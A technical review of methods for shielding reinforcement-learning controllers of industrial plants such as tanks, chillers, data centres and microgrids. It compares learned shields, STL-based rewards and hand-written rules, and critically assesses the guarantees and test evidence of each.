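Several methods estimate a plant's behaviour using data from a simulator or the plant itself, so that an engineer does not have to supply every flow range and delay. Data never cover everything a plant can do, so each method also needs a rule for behaviour missing from the data. A shield may allow unsafe actions if it treats all such behaviour as impossible, but it may block almost every action if it treats all of it as possible.

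### Automata built from the learner's log

In 2022, Waga and colleagues proposed learning the abstraction while the controller trains. They start with the safety automaton and a log of the learner's actions and the resulting readings, but no plant model. Their algorithm

1. arranges the log as a tree, in which each path from the root is a recorded sequence of actions and readings,
2. merges points in the tree whose recorded continuations agree, which turns the tree into a finite-state machine,
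3. solves the safety game on this machine to obtain a shield, and
4. repeats the procedure as the log grows.

Suppose the tank has overflowed after the valve opened at 96 litres. If the learner reaches 96 litres again by a different route and the algorithm merges the two situations, the shield blocks "open" in both.

The shield can therefore block some actions that the learner has never tried. But it has to allow actions that the log has no information about, because otherwise the learner could not explore. As a result, some violations must happen before the shield can prevent others. Waga and colleagues found that their shield made violations during training much rarer in simulated tasks, but the method does not guarantee that none will occur.

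### Simulations from a grid of states

*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes shields by simulating a model written in UPPAAL, so violations during the computation do no damage. The tool automates the method used for the oil pump's shield. The user supplies the model, an invariant, and a grid that divides each variable's range into a chosen number of cells.

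The tool spreads sample points evenly over each cell. If all the points in a cell satisfy the invariant, the cell belongs to a starting set S₀. From each point, the tool simulates each action one or more times until the controller's next decision, and records the cell in which the simulation ends. It then computes smaller and smaller sets:

Sᵢ₊₁ = the cells in Sᵢ from which at least one action leads only to cells in Sᵢ.

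Once the set stops shrinking, it is the winning region, as in the tank's safety game. Here, though, it is computed from recorded transitions instead of a hand-written list.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that the shield is safe if the list of transitions is complete. A list built from simulations may be incomplete, because a point between two samples can behave differently from both, and a random event may not occur in any simulation. Every missing transition makes the shield more permissive than it should be.

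With the probabilities that Waga and colleagues gave the tank, its level has a one in four chance of rising by 2 litres each second while the valve is open. If the tool simulates one second 20 times from a level of 98 litres, it misses this rise with a probability of 0.3%. After a miss, the shield would let the learner keep the valve open at 98 litres, which causes an overflow one time in four. If a rise happened in only 1% of seconds, the tool would miss it in all 20 simulations with a probability of 82%.

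The user therefore tests the result statistically. In the main example, a controller decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit a bouncing ball, and the ball must never come to rest. A controller trained only to save hits never hit the ball and failed all 10,000 test runs. A controller trained under the shield hit the ball about 35 times in each two-minute run and failed none of its 10,000 runs. This shows with 99% confidence that the shielded controller fails in at most 0.053% of runs.

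As with the oil pump, such a bound is weak for a plant that runs all year. It would allow 139 failures a year, and lowering that to one would take about 1.4 million failure-free runs. The test also covers only the tested controller. Another learner under the same shield may take an unsafe action that the first one had no incentive to take.

The ball's grid had 1.43 million cells, and the computation took 218 seconds. Choosing better variables helps more than adding cells. When the ball's energy replaced its height as a variable, 1,300 cells were enough and the computation took 5 seconds. A second algorithm merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions, which reduced the 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions. This reduction matters for industrial controllers with little memory.

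Brorholt and colleagues also tested the tool on models of a voltage converter, a random walk and a small water tank. The tool needed only 168 cells and 0.1 seconds for the tank, but the tank's outflow followed a fixed pattern, so the test could not show whether the tool finds rare flows. None of the tests used data from an industrial plant.

The tool derives the abstraction from a simulator that someone still has to build, and simulations cannot reveal a flow that the simulator leaves out.

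### Intervals instead of single estimates

If the level rose by 2 litres in 5 out of 20 recorded seconds, the best estimate of the probability of that rise is 25%, but the true value could easily be 10% or 45%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that handles this uncertainty by using a range for each probability. The shield requires a finite list of states and actions, samples of what happens after each action in each state, a safety formula in LTL and a permitted violation probability *p*.

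The algorithm first calculates an interval for the probability of each transition. If a transition never occurred in N samples, its interval runs from 0 to 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N), where τ is the permitted chance that this interval is wrong. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is no more than the sum of these chances over all transitions, which was at most 5% in the experiments.

The algorithm then combines the plant's states with those of the safety automaton and computes a risk β for each combined state. In states that violate the formula, β is 1. In all others, it is

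β(s) = min over actions *a* of max over probabilities μ in the intervals for (s, *a*) of the expected β at the next step.

The minimum means that the controller acts as safely as it can, and the maximum means that an adversary picks the worst probabilities in the intervals. If β exceeds *p* in the starting state, no shield exists.

Otherwise the shield starts with a violation budget of *p*. Each time the controller chooses an action, it also assigns every possible next state a budget no smaller than that state's β. The shield accepts the choice if the expected next budget, under the worst-case probabilities in the intervals, is no larger than the current budget. The formula then holds with probability at least 1 − *p* for all probabilities in the intervals. The intervals contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, so the guarantee applies to the real process with that confidence from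 the first training step.

The earlier shields with a risk threshold allowed the same risk again at every decision, but a budget limits the total risk over the whole trace. If *p* is 5%, the controller can take the 1.6% risk of opening the tank's valve at 94 litres only three times in the tank's entire life. After that, it has to open the valve at 93 litres or less.

With estimated probabilities, it can afford it less often. The tank's model has about 500 transitions, so each interval may be wrong with a probability of at most 0.01%. If a quarter of the samples show a rise of 2 litres, the intervals give roughly these results:

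| Samples per state and action | Highest probability of a 2-litre rise | Worst-case risk of opening at 94 litres | Openings at 94 litres allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 38% | 5.7% | none |
| 1,200 | 30% | 2.7% | 1 |
| 20,000 | 26% | 1.8% | 2 |
| Exact probability known | 25% | 1.6% | 3 |

Both this table and the guarantee depend on knowing which transitions are possible. Samples alone cannot rule out a transition, because the upper end of the interval for its probability never reaches zero. This is a serious problem for a tank that runs for years, because if every action carries even a tiny risk, a violation is eventually certain. The controller can therefore meet a 95% threshold only if it eventually stays in states where no violation is possible.

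The paper addresses this by assuming a minimum probability for every transition that can occur. If this minimum is 1%, enough samples can show that no transition is missing. For the tank, this requires at least 1,350 samples for each state and action, even where the outcome is always the same. But a pressure surge that affects one second in 10,000 would violate the assumption, and the samples would probably not include a surge.

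The experiments used a media streaming task, a grid world and a version of Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 simulator samples for each state and action. In a Pacman variant, the smallest sample sizes gave intervals too wide for any shield to exist. With more samples, the controllers' rewards approached those possible with exact probabilities. Controllers with shields computed from single estimates instead of intervals often earned good rewards with few samples but failed to meet the safety threshold.

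The safety measurements were coarse, with 15 episodes in each of three repetitions. A controller that fails in 5% of episodes would pass all 45 about one time in ten, so the evidence for the guarantee is mainly the proof. The samples came from a simulator before training began, so collecting them broke no safety limits on a real system. None of the tasks was an industrial process.

### A backup controller that is already safe

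A controller that learns on the plant needs a safe way to act before it has any data. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, assumes that the engineer already has a simple backup controller and an invariant set. The invariant set is a region inside the limits that the system never leaves while the backup controller is running, whatever disturbances occur. The system must start in this region.

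For a tank with an adjustable inflow valve, the backup controller might close the valve further as the level rises, and the invariant set might be all levels from 40 to 60 litres. The learner can take the level to 80 litres if the backup controller could still bring it back to that range.

To check this, the shield has to predict how the plant will react. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next change in each reading as a mean with a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small where the model has a lot of data and grows with the distance from them. Before each action, the shield

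1. predicts the result of the learner's proposed action,
2. predicts up to N further steps with the backup controller in charge, carrying the uncertainty forward from step to step,
3. draws a region around each prediction that is meant to contain the true state with a chosen probability, and
4. carries out the proposed action if all these regions lie within the limits and the last one lies in the invariant set. Otherwise it uses the backup controller's action.

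The plant's response goes into the data for the Gaussian process. The learner trains on short simulations that use the same model, so its unshielded attempts never reach the plant.

If each decision may fail with probability εₜ, and these probabilities add up to ε over the whole run, the shielded controller stays within the limits with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof assumes that the plant responds smoothly, that prediction errors are nearly normally distributed, and that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated uncertainty covers its actual errors. Calibration may also fail, with probability δ.

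The formula in the paper sets the size of each region for one limit at one step. With two limits and 100 predicted steps, the risk of a decision could in theory be up to 200 times εₜ. A plant that makes one decision a second would also need a very small εₜ, because keeping the risk for a year to 1% leaves about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each decision. The regions would then have to extend about 6.2 standard deviations, and few real disturbances follow a normal distribution that far out.

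Goodall tested the method on ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and steering around obstacles. At the end of training, the method had no violations on any task. On seven, it earned the highest reward among the methods that had no violations, although two of its competitors knew the exact dynamics. Some violations occurred early in training despite the backup controller, because the shield used a model that was not yet well calibrated to determine when the backup should take over.

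In the most complex task, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables had to hop without falling. The robot never fell, but the shield replaced the learner's action at every step. Goodall attributes this to the simple backup controller and the small invariant set.

Finding the invariant set also requires knowledge of the plant. For the robot, it came from a simplified version of the simulator's equations. For the tank, proving that the level stays between 40 and 60 litres requires bounds on the inflow and the draw, which the data were meant to replace. This proof is easier than one for the whole tank because it covers only a simple controller in a small region. A plant that has run for years on simple rules also has a good candidate for the backup controller, though its records do not prove that this controller can handle every disturbance.

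### Learning the risk of each action

Goodall and Belardinelli's method also switches between a task controller and a backup controller, but it learns both. It handles rules that need memory because both controllers receive the state of the safety automaton along with the plant's state.

The backup controller is trained with a penalty of 1 for reaching the automaton's unsafe states and 0 otherwise. Early and late violations count equally, so minimizing the expected penalty minimizes the probability of ever violating the rule. When the task controller proposes an action, the shield estimates the probability of a violation within the next H steps if the backup controller takes over after that action. If the estimate exceeds the permitted risk εₜ, the backup controller acts instead.

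There are three ways to obtain the estimate:

| Mode | Source of the estimate | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Calculation from known transition probabilities | From the first step |
| Model-based | Calculation or simulation with probabilities counted from experience | With high probability, after enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | Estimated directly, without a model | Once learning has converged |

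In the model-free mode, the shield stores an estimated risk for each state, action and number of remaining steps. If an action leads to a violation, its estimate moves towards 1. Otherwise, its estimate moves towards the one for the backup controller's action in the next state, with one step fewer remaining. This requires little computation, but the shield needs data from violations to learn which actions are dangerous.

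If the permitted risks εₜ add up to at most ε, the rule holds with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof requires the backup controller to be at least this safe from every starting state. An untrained one probably isn't, so the learned modes can break limits early in training. The guarantee also requires H to be long enough to reveal every dangerous action. A few seconds are enough for the tank's three-second hold, but H has to be about 1,000 seconds if the tank runs dry because the outflow slightly exceeds the inflow.

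Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how many visits are enough for the model-based mode. The number grows with the number of states and with (H/ε′)², where ε′ is the permitted error in the risk estimate. For a tank with 100 levels and two actions, H = 3 and ε′ = 1%, the constant in their proof gives about 14 million visits for every level and action. At one visit a second, covering all 200 combinations would take 88 years. This worst-case figure ignores how few levels the tank can reach in one second, and far fewer visits may be enough in practice. But it shows that an operating plant could not obtain this guarantee by trial and error.

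The main experiments used small simulated tasks such as grid worlds and a version of Pacman. Four tasks required a safety probability of 95% or 96%, and both learned modes reached it on all four. Five required 99%, and each mode reached it on only one. Some of the misses were narrow, such as 98.6%, but the model-free controller for Pacman still broke its rule in about 11% of episodes at the end of training. Goodall and Belardinelli write that the results match the theoretical constraint in almost all cases, which is too favorable a summary of the 99% tasks.

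They also combined the method with neural networks that learn a model from images. In the video game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The automaton for this rule counts steps, just as one for a hold time does. The shielded learner's violation rate was 0.025%, compared with 0.18% for the same learner without safety measures. A penalty-based method had a slightly lower rate of 0.019% but scored only 580 points instead of 2,700.

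This version has no useful guarantee. It allows a 1% risk at each decision, and an episode lasts up to 27,000 steps, so the permitted risks can add up to far more than 100%. Like the other methods, it was not tested on an industrial process.

### Hold times in learned models

No method has to learn a minimum hold time from data, but the shield needs to know about it to predict the level correctly while the valve cannot move. The methods differ in how they can include it:

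| Method | Can it express a minimum hold time? |
|---|---|
| Waga and colleagues | Yes, in the safety automaton |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Yes, with a timer and an error state in the simulation model |
| *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Yes, as part of the LTL formula |
| Goodall | No, only limits on the current state |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | Yes, in the safety automaton |

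The UPPAAL tool accepts only invariants, but a timing rule can be expressed as one if the model enters an error state whenever the valve moves too early. The invariant is then that the model is never in this state. The timer also has to be one of the grid's variables, because the tool resets every variable missing from the grid to its initial value before each simulation. If the timer is missing and its initial value marks the valve as free to move, the tool treats the valve as able to close at every decision. It would then allow the valve to open at 97 litres, since one second adds at most 2 litres. But the valve has to stay open for three seconds, so the tank can reach 103 litres.

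Brorholt and colleagues warn that omitting a variable can make a shield unsafe. They advise omitting one only if it always has the same value when the controller acts, or if it merely tracks something like cost. A hold timer meets neither condition.

The robust shield's violation budget covers the whole formula, so with a budget of 5%, the controller may deliberately break the hold time in up to 5% of runs if switching early saves energy. After that, the formula is permanently false, β is 1, and the shield allows every action for the rest of the run, including one that makes the tank overflow. It is safer to enforce the hold time separately with a timer that has no budget, and to include the timer in the plant model so that the shield still accounts for it.

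Gaussian processes are a poor fit for hold times. The proof assumes smooth behaviour, but the time since the last switch, if added as another reading, would drop to zero at every switch. The backup controller would also break the hold time, because it recalculates its command from the readings at every step and so would keep adjusting the valve.

Hold times do not require more plant data, because the flows through the tank do not depend on the count in the automaton. If the level rises from 50 to 52 litres while the valve is open, this observation applies to every count at which the valve may be open. Goodall and Belardinelli use this idea to update the estimates for all automaton states after each step. Without these extra updates, the model-free learner converged much more slowly and was less safe in a task with a 22-state automaton.

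### What a running plant can record

The most important samples are the hardest to get. Estimating what happens when the valve is open at 99 litres requires leaving it open at that level. With the tank's assumed probabilities, the level then rises in three seconds out of four, and every rise is an overflow. Collecting the 1,350 samples mentioned above for this one combination of level and action would cause about 1,000 overflows.

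Plant records contain only the situations that the existing controller brings about, so they do not supply the missing dynamics. If the controller always closes the valve at 90 litres, years of records contain no example of an open valve at 95 litres.

This gap affects the methods differently. When an action has no samples, the robust shield's intervals run from 0 to 1, so it treats the action as dangerous. A well-calibrated Gaussian process gives the action high uncertainty, so the backup controller takes over. In both cases the gap reduces performance but not safety. In a shield that relies on recorded transitions, the same gap can make an action look safe. The learned backup controller of Goodall and Belardinelli has a similar weakness, because in their convergence proof its cost estimates all start at zero, the value for an action without risk.

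An engineer who knows that the inflow does not depend on the level can combine samples from all levels, so data from the middle of the tank is also useful near the top. To show with 95% confidence that the level rises by 3 litres in at most 0.05% of seconds with an open valve, the engineer then needs about three hours of recording without such a rise. With separate samples for each level, this takes about 23 days, and many of the samples have to come from an almost full tank.

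Someone has to check that combining the samples is justified. Mains pressure hardly depends on the level in the tank, but water flows out of an outlet at the bottom faster when the tank is full. If a float valve throttles the inflow near the top, measurements from the middle overestimate the inflow there, but this error is on the safe side. The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent. Three hours of readings from a single night may all reflect the same mains pressure, so recordings are better spread over different days and seasons.

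Engineers can deliberately collect some data near the limits before a plant goes into service. For example, they can fill the tank to the brim with the drain open and someone standing by, or run the pump briefly at its rated flow. Such tests provide a few dozen samples at most, which is enough to find a large error in a flow range. But if an event has not occurred in 30 samples, its probability may still be as high as 12%, at the usual 95% confidence.

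## Penalties, built-in rules and enforced formulas in practice

A shield needs a plant model, either written by an engineer or estimated from data. Many learned controllers run without a shield computed from formulas. Instead, their designers put the limits into the reward or write rules by hand that correct the controller's commands. Such controllers have cooled large buildings and a commercial data centre.

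### Robustness values as rewards

A formula can also shape the reward instead of blocking actions. The robustness value is an obvious candidate. If a tank must hold between 1 and 100 litres and a pump's flow must stay at or below 30 litres a minute, the value at one instant is the smallest of three margins:

min(100 − *level*, *level* − 1, 30 − *flow*).

At 96 litres and 28 litres a minute, the three margins are 4, 95 and 2, so the robustness value is 2. The learner can raise it by slowing the pump, but not by lowering the level.

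This comparison between 4 litres and 2 litres a minute has no physical meaning, and it depends on the units:

| Units | Upper level margin | Flow margin | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litres and litres a minute | 4 | 2 | flow |
| Cubic metres and litres a second | 0.004 | 0.033 | level |
| Share of the permitted range | 4% | 7% | level |

All the margins are positive, so the limits hold in any units. But in the first row the learner earns more reward by slowing the pump, and in the other two rows it earns more by lowering the level. Dividing by the permitted range removes the units but treats 1% of the tank as equal to 1% of the pump's rating. An engineer who thinks an overflow is worse than a slightly fast pump has to choose a different scale.

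Hold times can introduce errors measured in seconds alongside those in other units. For example, a valve might count as open when its position is at least 50%, and be required to stay open for three seconds. The usual robustness value is −50 whether the valve closes fully after half a second or after 2.9 seconds. Other versions of robustness measure errors in time, so the second closure would miss by only 0.1 seconds. To combine that error with one measured in litres, someone has to choose a conversion between seconds and litres.

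The robustness value also rewards distance from the limits for its own sake. For the tank's level, the value is highest at 50.5 litres, so a learner that receives no other reward keeps the tank half full however much energy this takes. Adding an energy term requires choosing its weight, which is as hard as choosing the size of a penalty.

### Why timed formulas need memory

The robustness value of "always" is the smallest margin over the whole trace, but reinforcement learning adds up rewards. If the learner receives 100 − *level* at every step, the levels 98, 98 and 98 give rewards that add up to 6, and the levels 50, 50 and 101 give 99. The second trace overflows but scores far higher. Rewarding the minimum margin avoids this, but the reward then depends on earlier readings that the learner may not have.

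Timed formulas have the same problem. If a high level must come down within 10 minutes, a reading of 93 litres is acceptable when the level has been high for two minutes but violates the rule after eleven. One remedy is to give the learner all readings from the last 10 minutes, which is 600 numbers at one reading a second.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) presents a method that stores only the times the formula still needs. It translates the formula into a timed automaton that can split into copies, each with its own clock. For the 10-minute rule, one copy keeps checking for high readings. Each high reading starts another copy with its clock at zero, which accepts if the level comes down in time and rejects if it does not.

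A reward machine keeps the list of copies and calculates the reward from it. The copies share a total weight of 1. At each step, the learner receives a small reward, such as 0.1, multiplied by the total weight of the copies in accepting states. The list is also part of the learner's input, so the learner can distinguish the two-minute case from the eleven-minute case.

To encourage a margin, Bozkurt and colleagues treat readings near a limit as uncertain. In their example, a position exactly on the boundary counts as inside the target region with a probability of 0.5. The probability is 0.6 at 0.1 units inside the boundary and 1 from 0.5 units inwards. The width of this band again depends on scale.

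They avoid maximising the average robustness value because a high average can hide frequent violations. For example, a controller that stays 20 litres clear of the limits on nine days out of ten and overflows by 5 litres on the tenth averages 17.5 litres, while one that always stays 3 litres clear averages 3.

Rewards are scaled so that the best possible expected total is 1, and Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a controller with this total satisfies the formula with probability 1. According to the proof, such a controller must earn the full reward at every step. A copy that is still waiting for the level to come down earns nothing, so a controller that lets the level stay high for five permitted minutes falls short of 1 and is not covered by the guarantee. Training also cannot show that a total is exactly 1.

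In simulated tasks, a signal had to rise above 3, later fall below −3, return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit, and stay between −6 and 6 throughout. Bozkurt and colleagues report that their controllers satisfied the formulas more often than controllers trained on robustness values. The paper prints the conditions for the middle region as *x* − 2 ≥ 0 and −(*x* + 2) ≥ 0, but no value of *x* satisfies both. The correct conditions would be 2 − *x* ≥ 0 and *x* + 2 ≥ 0. The software may have the right signs, but this mistake is easy to make in any STL formula, and testing the formula on a single hand-made trace would reveal it.

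Most plant limits do not need a reward machine. The 10-minute rule, for example, requires only one counter, for the time since the level became high. Reward machines are more useful for nested formulas whose clocks overlap.

### Evaluating a formula at run time

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, keep the formula out of the reward and evaluate it while the controller runs. Their plant is a simulated F-16 engine. A learned controller sets the throttle ten times a second, and during the last 10 seconds of a one-minute run the airspeed must be within 5% of its target:

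G[50,60](|*speed* − *target*| / *target* ≤ 0.05).

Their shield relies on conformal prediction, a method that uses a predictor's past errors to put a bound on its future ones. It works as follows:

1. A linear equation predicts the airspeed one step ahead from the current airspeed, engine power and throttle.
2. On data not used to fit the equation, the software finds a bound that 70% of the errors stay within.
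3. For each throttle setting within reach, the shield predicts six steps ahead and calculates the lowest robustness value that the error bound allows.
4. It applies the least restrictive setting with a positive value. If there is none, it applies the setting with the highest value.

Beirami and Islam trained the controller once and then tested it under increasingly difficult conditions, with a narrower permitted error each time. The hardest test combined a different aerodynamic model, a throttle cap, noise, delays and a sudden change of target. These are the shares of runs that satisfied the formula, with 20 runs for each entry:

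| Disturbances | Permitted error | No shield | Rate limit on the throttle | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | 3% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong | 2% | 60% | 75% | 95% |

In the hardest test, the conformal shield succeeded in 19 runs, the rate limit in 15 and the unshielded controller in 12. The difference between 19 and 12 is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 19 and 15 could easily be. Although the paper calls the rate limit a rule-based STL shield, it only restricts how fast the throttle can change and evaluates no formula. A good hand-written rule might have done better than the rate limit.

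The average robustness value was 0.017 with either shield, even though one failed five times and the other once, which supports the warning about averages.

Beirami and Islam overstate the result when they call it a strong probabilistic safety guarantee. The 70% bound applies to a single step. If the errors at six steps were independent, all six would stay within it only about 12% of the time. Beirami and Islam also measured the errors in undisturbed conditions, so the bound may not hold under a different aerodynamic model. The method can widen the bound to allow for moderate changes, but only if someone knows how large they will be. Six steps also cover only 0.6 seconds, which would be too short for a valve that must stay open for three seconds.

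### Chillers and a data centre

Luo and colleagues also check predicted readings against limits, but without temporal logic. Their engineers write each limit as an inequality in a configuration file, for example that the highest reading of a temperature sensor over the coming period may be at most 45 °F (about 7 °C). With a 15-minute prediction horizon, this inequality is equivalent to the STL formula G[0,15](*temperature* ≤ 45), whose robustness value is 45 minus the highest reading.

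Every five minutes, the software generates up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy the limits on settings. Ten neural networks then predict the sensor readings for each candidate. The controller takes their average prediction, adds one standard deviation as a margin, and discards the candidate if the result is above the limit.

The two-hour rule for chillers did not fit this scheme because the networks predict only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote rules by hand for the number of running chillers and left the other settings to the learned controller.

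They also kept the conventional control system, which had its own safety checks and could change an action before the equipment received it. It took over completely if the learned controller exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action, and the operators could switch back to it at any time.

Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action. The engineers discovered this on the running system and had to work out with the building's operators which limits to relax. A consistency check could have found contradictions between limits on settings in advance, even if the limits were not written in temporal logic.

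A controller can meet a limit on a sensor reading even when the true temperature exceeds it. In one case, the water in a shared pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F, but the chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which still met the limit. If the pipe sensor was the faulty one, the water was too warm. A shield that used the pipe sensor would have allowed this too.

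Wong and colleagues recommend a two-level controller. The upper level either switches chillers on or off or hands control, for between 5 minutes and 4 hours, to the lower level, which adjusts the water temperatures. In simulated 12-hour runs, this controller used 10% less energy than a single learner that switched every 5 minutes, and 17% less than a set of hand-written rules. However, nothing enforced the long gaps between its switches.

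Another of their controllers could switch chillers only once an hour, which guaranteed a hold time but made the temperature limit harder to meet, much as a long hold time does for the tank. The controller sometimes turned off every chiller to save energy, and the building then became too warm. Wong and colleagues had not tested any of these controllers in a real building.

The best case for penalties comes from a commercial data centre in China. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller entirely on past records, so it never had to explore on the real plant. It sets the fan speeds and water valves of up to 11 cooling units in a server room. Its reward contains a penalty of this form for each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply cold air:

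ln(1 + exp(*temperature* − *limit*)).

With a limit of 25 °C, the penalty is 0.05 at 22 °C, 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at 27 °C. Because the penalty starts before the limit is reached, training favours keeping the temperature some distance below it. Training also favours actions close to those recorded from a cautious conventional controller.

The system ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024. Zhan and colleagues report no violations and energy savings of 14 to 21%. At first, the data centre let it control only 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them.

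This is a better record than most shields have, since few have run on real equipment. But 2,000 hours is a short time for observing rare events. If violations occur independently, seeing none in that time is compatible with a rate of up to about 13 a year, at 95% confidence. The good record also does not extend to learned controllers in general, since two others let the air become too warm when Zhan and colleagues tested them on a small system with 22 servers.

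The savings are in the electricity used by the cooling units, relative to that used by the servers, and exclude the machines that supply the cold water. The learned controller ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves slightly wider, which Zhan and colleagues expect to add little to energy use on the water side. The saving for the whole cooling system may be smaller.

### A microgrid with hand-written shields

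*Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) deals with limits much like those of the tank and the oil pump. It simulates a village whose power comes from its own wind turbine, battery and two fuel generators. Demand varies between 180 and 540 kilowatts. Every minute, the learned controller sets the battery's power and chooses whether to start a generator, stop one or leave both as they are. It is trained to save fuel and avoid wearing out the battery.

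A separate piece of hand-written code enforces the limits of each device, and higher-level code enforces the limits that involve several devices. The paper describes this code in words and pseudocode, not in temporal logic. The last column shows how one could write each limit as a formula, with times in minutes, ignoring the emergency reserves:

| Limit | How the code enforces it | Possible formula |
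|---|---|---|
| The battery stays between 10% and 90% full, or down to 5% in an emergency | It reduces the requested battery power | G(10 ≤ *charge* ≤ 90) |
| A generator warms up for 3 minutes at 100 kW | State machine with a timer | G(↑*start* → G[0,3) *power* = 100) |
| A generator cools down for 5 minutes at 0 kW | State machine with a timer | G(↑*stop* → G[0,5) *power* = 0) |
| Once on, a generator runs for at least 30 minutes | Counter that overrides early stops | G(↑*on* → G[0,30) *on*) |
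| In normal running, a generator delivers 120 to 400 kW, or up to 440 in an emergency | It adjusts the requested power | G(*normal* → 120 ≤ *power* ≤ 400) |
| A generator's average over its last 48 hours of operation is at most 280 kW | Stored readings and a cap on power | G(*average* ≤ 280) |
| The second generator runs only if the first does | State machine | G(*on2* → *on1*) |
| Both generators run at the same percentage of their rated power | It divides the requested power between them | G(*both* → *share1* = *share2*) |
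| Supply equals demand | It uses wind first, then fuel, then adjusts the battery | G(*supply* = *demand*) |

Most of these rules need only the current readings or a timer. The last one also needs planning ahead, because a generator that starts to shut down cannot deliver normal power again for eight minutes, five to cool down and three to warm up. If demand rises during that time, there is a blackout.

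Before each command, the code therefore runs two simulations of the next nine minutes, in which it orders a generator start at every later step. In the first, the battery discharges at full power, demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates on record, and the devices may use their emergency reserves. In the second, demand and wind stay constant and the reserves are unavailable. If either simulation shows a shortage, the code changes "stop" to "no change", or "no change" to "start".

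Solving a safety game would settle the same question for all states in advance, but the game would have to cover nearly 190 million combinations. This count takes the battery's charge in steps of 1%, demand and wind in steps of 10 kilowatts, and about 39 timer states for each generator. Tracking the 48-hour averages would multiply it again. Simulating from the current state, including all the other rules, takes less than 0.05 seconds.

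The drawback is that the code checks only for problems its programmers anticipated. As described, the simulations check for shortages, but the limits also forbid a surplus. Suppose the battery is 90% full, demand is 180 kilowatts and one generator is running. If the controller starts the second, the two must deliver at least 240 kilowatts between them once it has warmed up, and the battery can't take the extra 60. Neither generator may stop until it has run for 30 minutes. No such case appeared in the tests, and a surplus is less serious than a shortage. A safety game built from G(*supply* = *demand*) would have covered both shortages and surpluses.

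Nine minutes is also short compared with 48 hours. A generator that has reached its average limit cannot deliver more in the next minute than it did in the minute that drops out of the 48-hour record without exceeding that limit. If it delivered little in that earlier minute, little power is available now, and the simulations may show the shortage too late to prevent it.

Nekoei and colleagues tested the controller on 100 days spread over ten months, using a year of recorded demand and wind. It used 24% less fuel than the rules that operators currently use, with similar battery wear, and violated no limit. The comparison with penalties is especially useful because the plant was the same:

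- A learner without the nine-minute check, which received a penalty for shortages, used more fuel and still caused some shortages.
- A learner that adjusted its penalties automatically during training avoided shortages but used more fuel than the shielded one.
- A learner that had the check and also received a penalty each time the check changed its command kept the generators on longer and wasted fuel.

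The shielded learner without penalties did best. A controller that chose its commands at random performed poorly even with the rules in place, so the savings came from learning.

All of this assumes exact readings of the battery and generators. The worst-case simulation also assumes that demand and wind never change faster than they have before. If the record rates come from the same year as the test days, no test day could exceed them, so the tests could not check this assumption.

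### Choosing between formulas and rules

| System | Tested on | How it handles limits | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | two real sites | Predictions, inequalities and hand-written chiller rules | no |
| Wong and colleagues | simulation | Rewards and a two-part controller | no |
| Zhan and colleagues | real data centre | Penalties and closeness to past actions | no |
| Nekoei and colleagues | simulation | Hand-written rules and a nine-minute simulation | no |
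| Beirami and Islam | simulation | STL formula evaluated at run time | yes |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | simulation | Rewards computed from an STL formula | yes |

Neither of the two systems that ran on real equipment used temporal logic. This is evidence that good results don't require it, but only weak evidence about whether formulas would have made these plants safer, because nobody tried them there.

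Penalties work well for limits where a small violation does little harm, such as a room being half a degree too warm. They need no list of forbidden actions, and they let the controller balance comfort against energy use. They are a poor choice on their own for preventing an overflow or a blackout.

Hand-written rules are better for limits on the controller's own commands. A 30-minute minimum run time takes a few lines of code, and the people who maintain the plant can read them. Nekoei and colleagues argue that formal shields are tedious to design and easy to get wrong, which is a fair criticism for such limits. A hand-written rule also suits the 48-hour average, which is simple to calculate from stored readings. An automaton that tracked it reading by reading would be enormous, so an engineer writing a formula would have to treat the average as a signal that other software supplies.

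The case for formulas is strongest where limits interact. An engineer who writes the tank's 93-litre rule by hand has to recalculate it after every relevant change to the plant, whereas software can recalculate it from a formula. Engineers can also use the same formula to check old records, test a new control program and find out whether two limits conflict.

Formulas save less work than they may seem to, because the hardest part is deciding exactly what the limits are, before any formula is written. The building managers who worked with Luo and colleagues had never had to state their limits so precisely, and finding the right list took a long time. Hand-written rules require the same effort, so the extra work for formulas is mainly building the plant model and training people to read the formulas.

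An engineer can also use formulas to design the rules. The solution to the tank's safety game can be implemented with a timer and a few comparisons with the level, and the oil pump's controller is a short table. Maintenance staff can check either without knowing temporal logic. If the game is too large to solve, as it may be for the microgrid, the engineer can write the rules by hand and use software to search for traces that violate the formulas. The case of the full battery and the second generator would be a good first test.

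None of these methods replaces a conventional interlock, a fixed device or program that forces an action when a reading reaches a set value. A float switch that cuts power to the inflow valve at 98 litres costs little, and it still works if the main level sensor sticks or the learned controller's computer fails. A switch that inspectors have already approved can stay as it is when a plant adds a learned controller.

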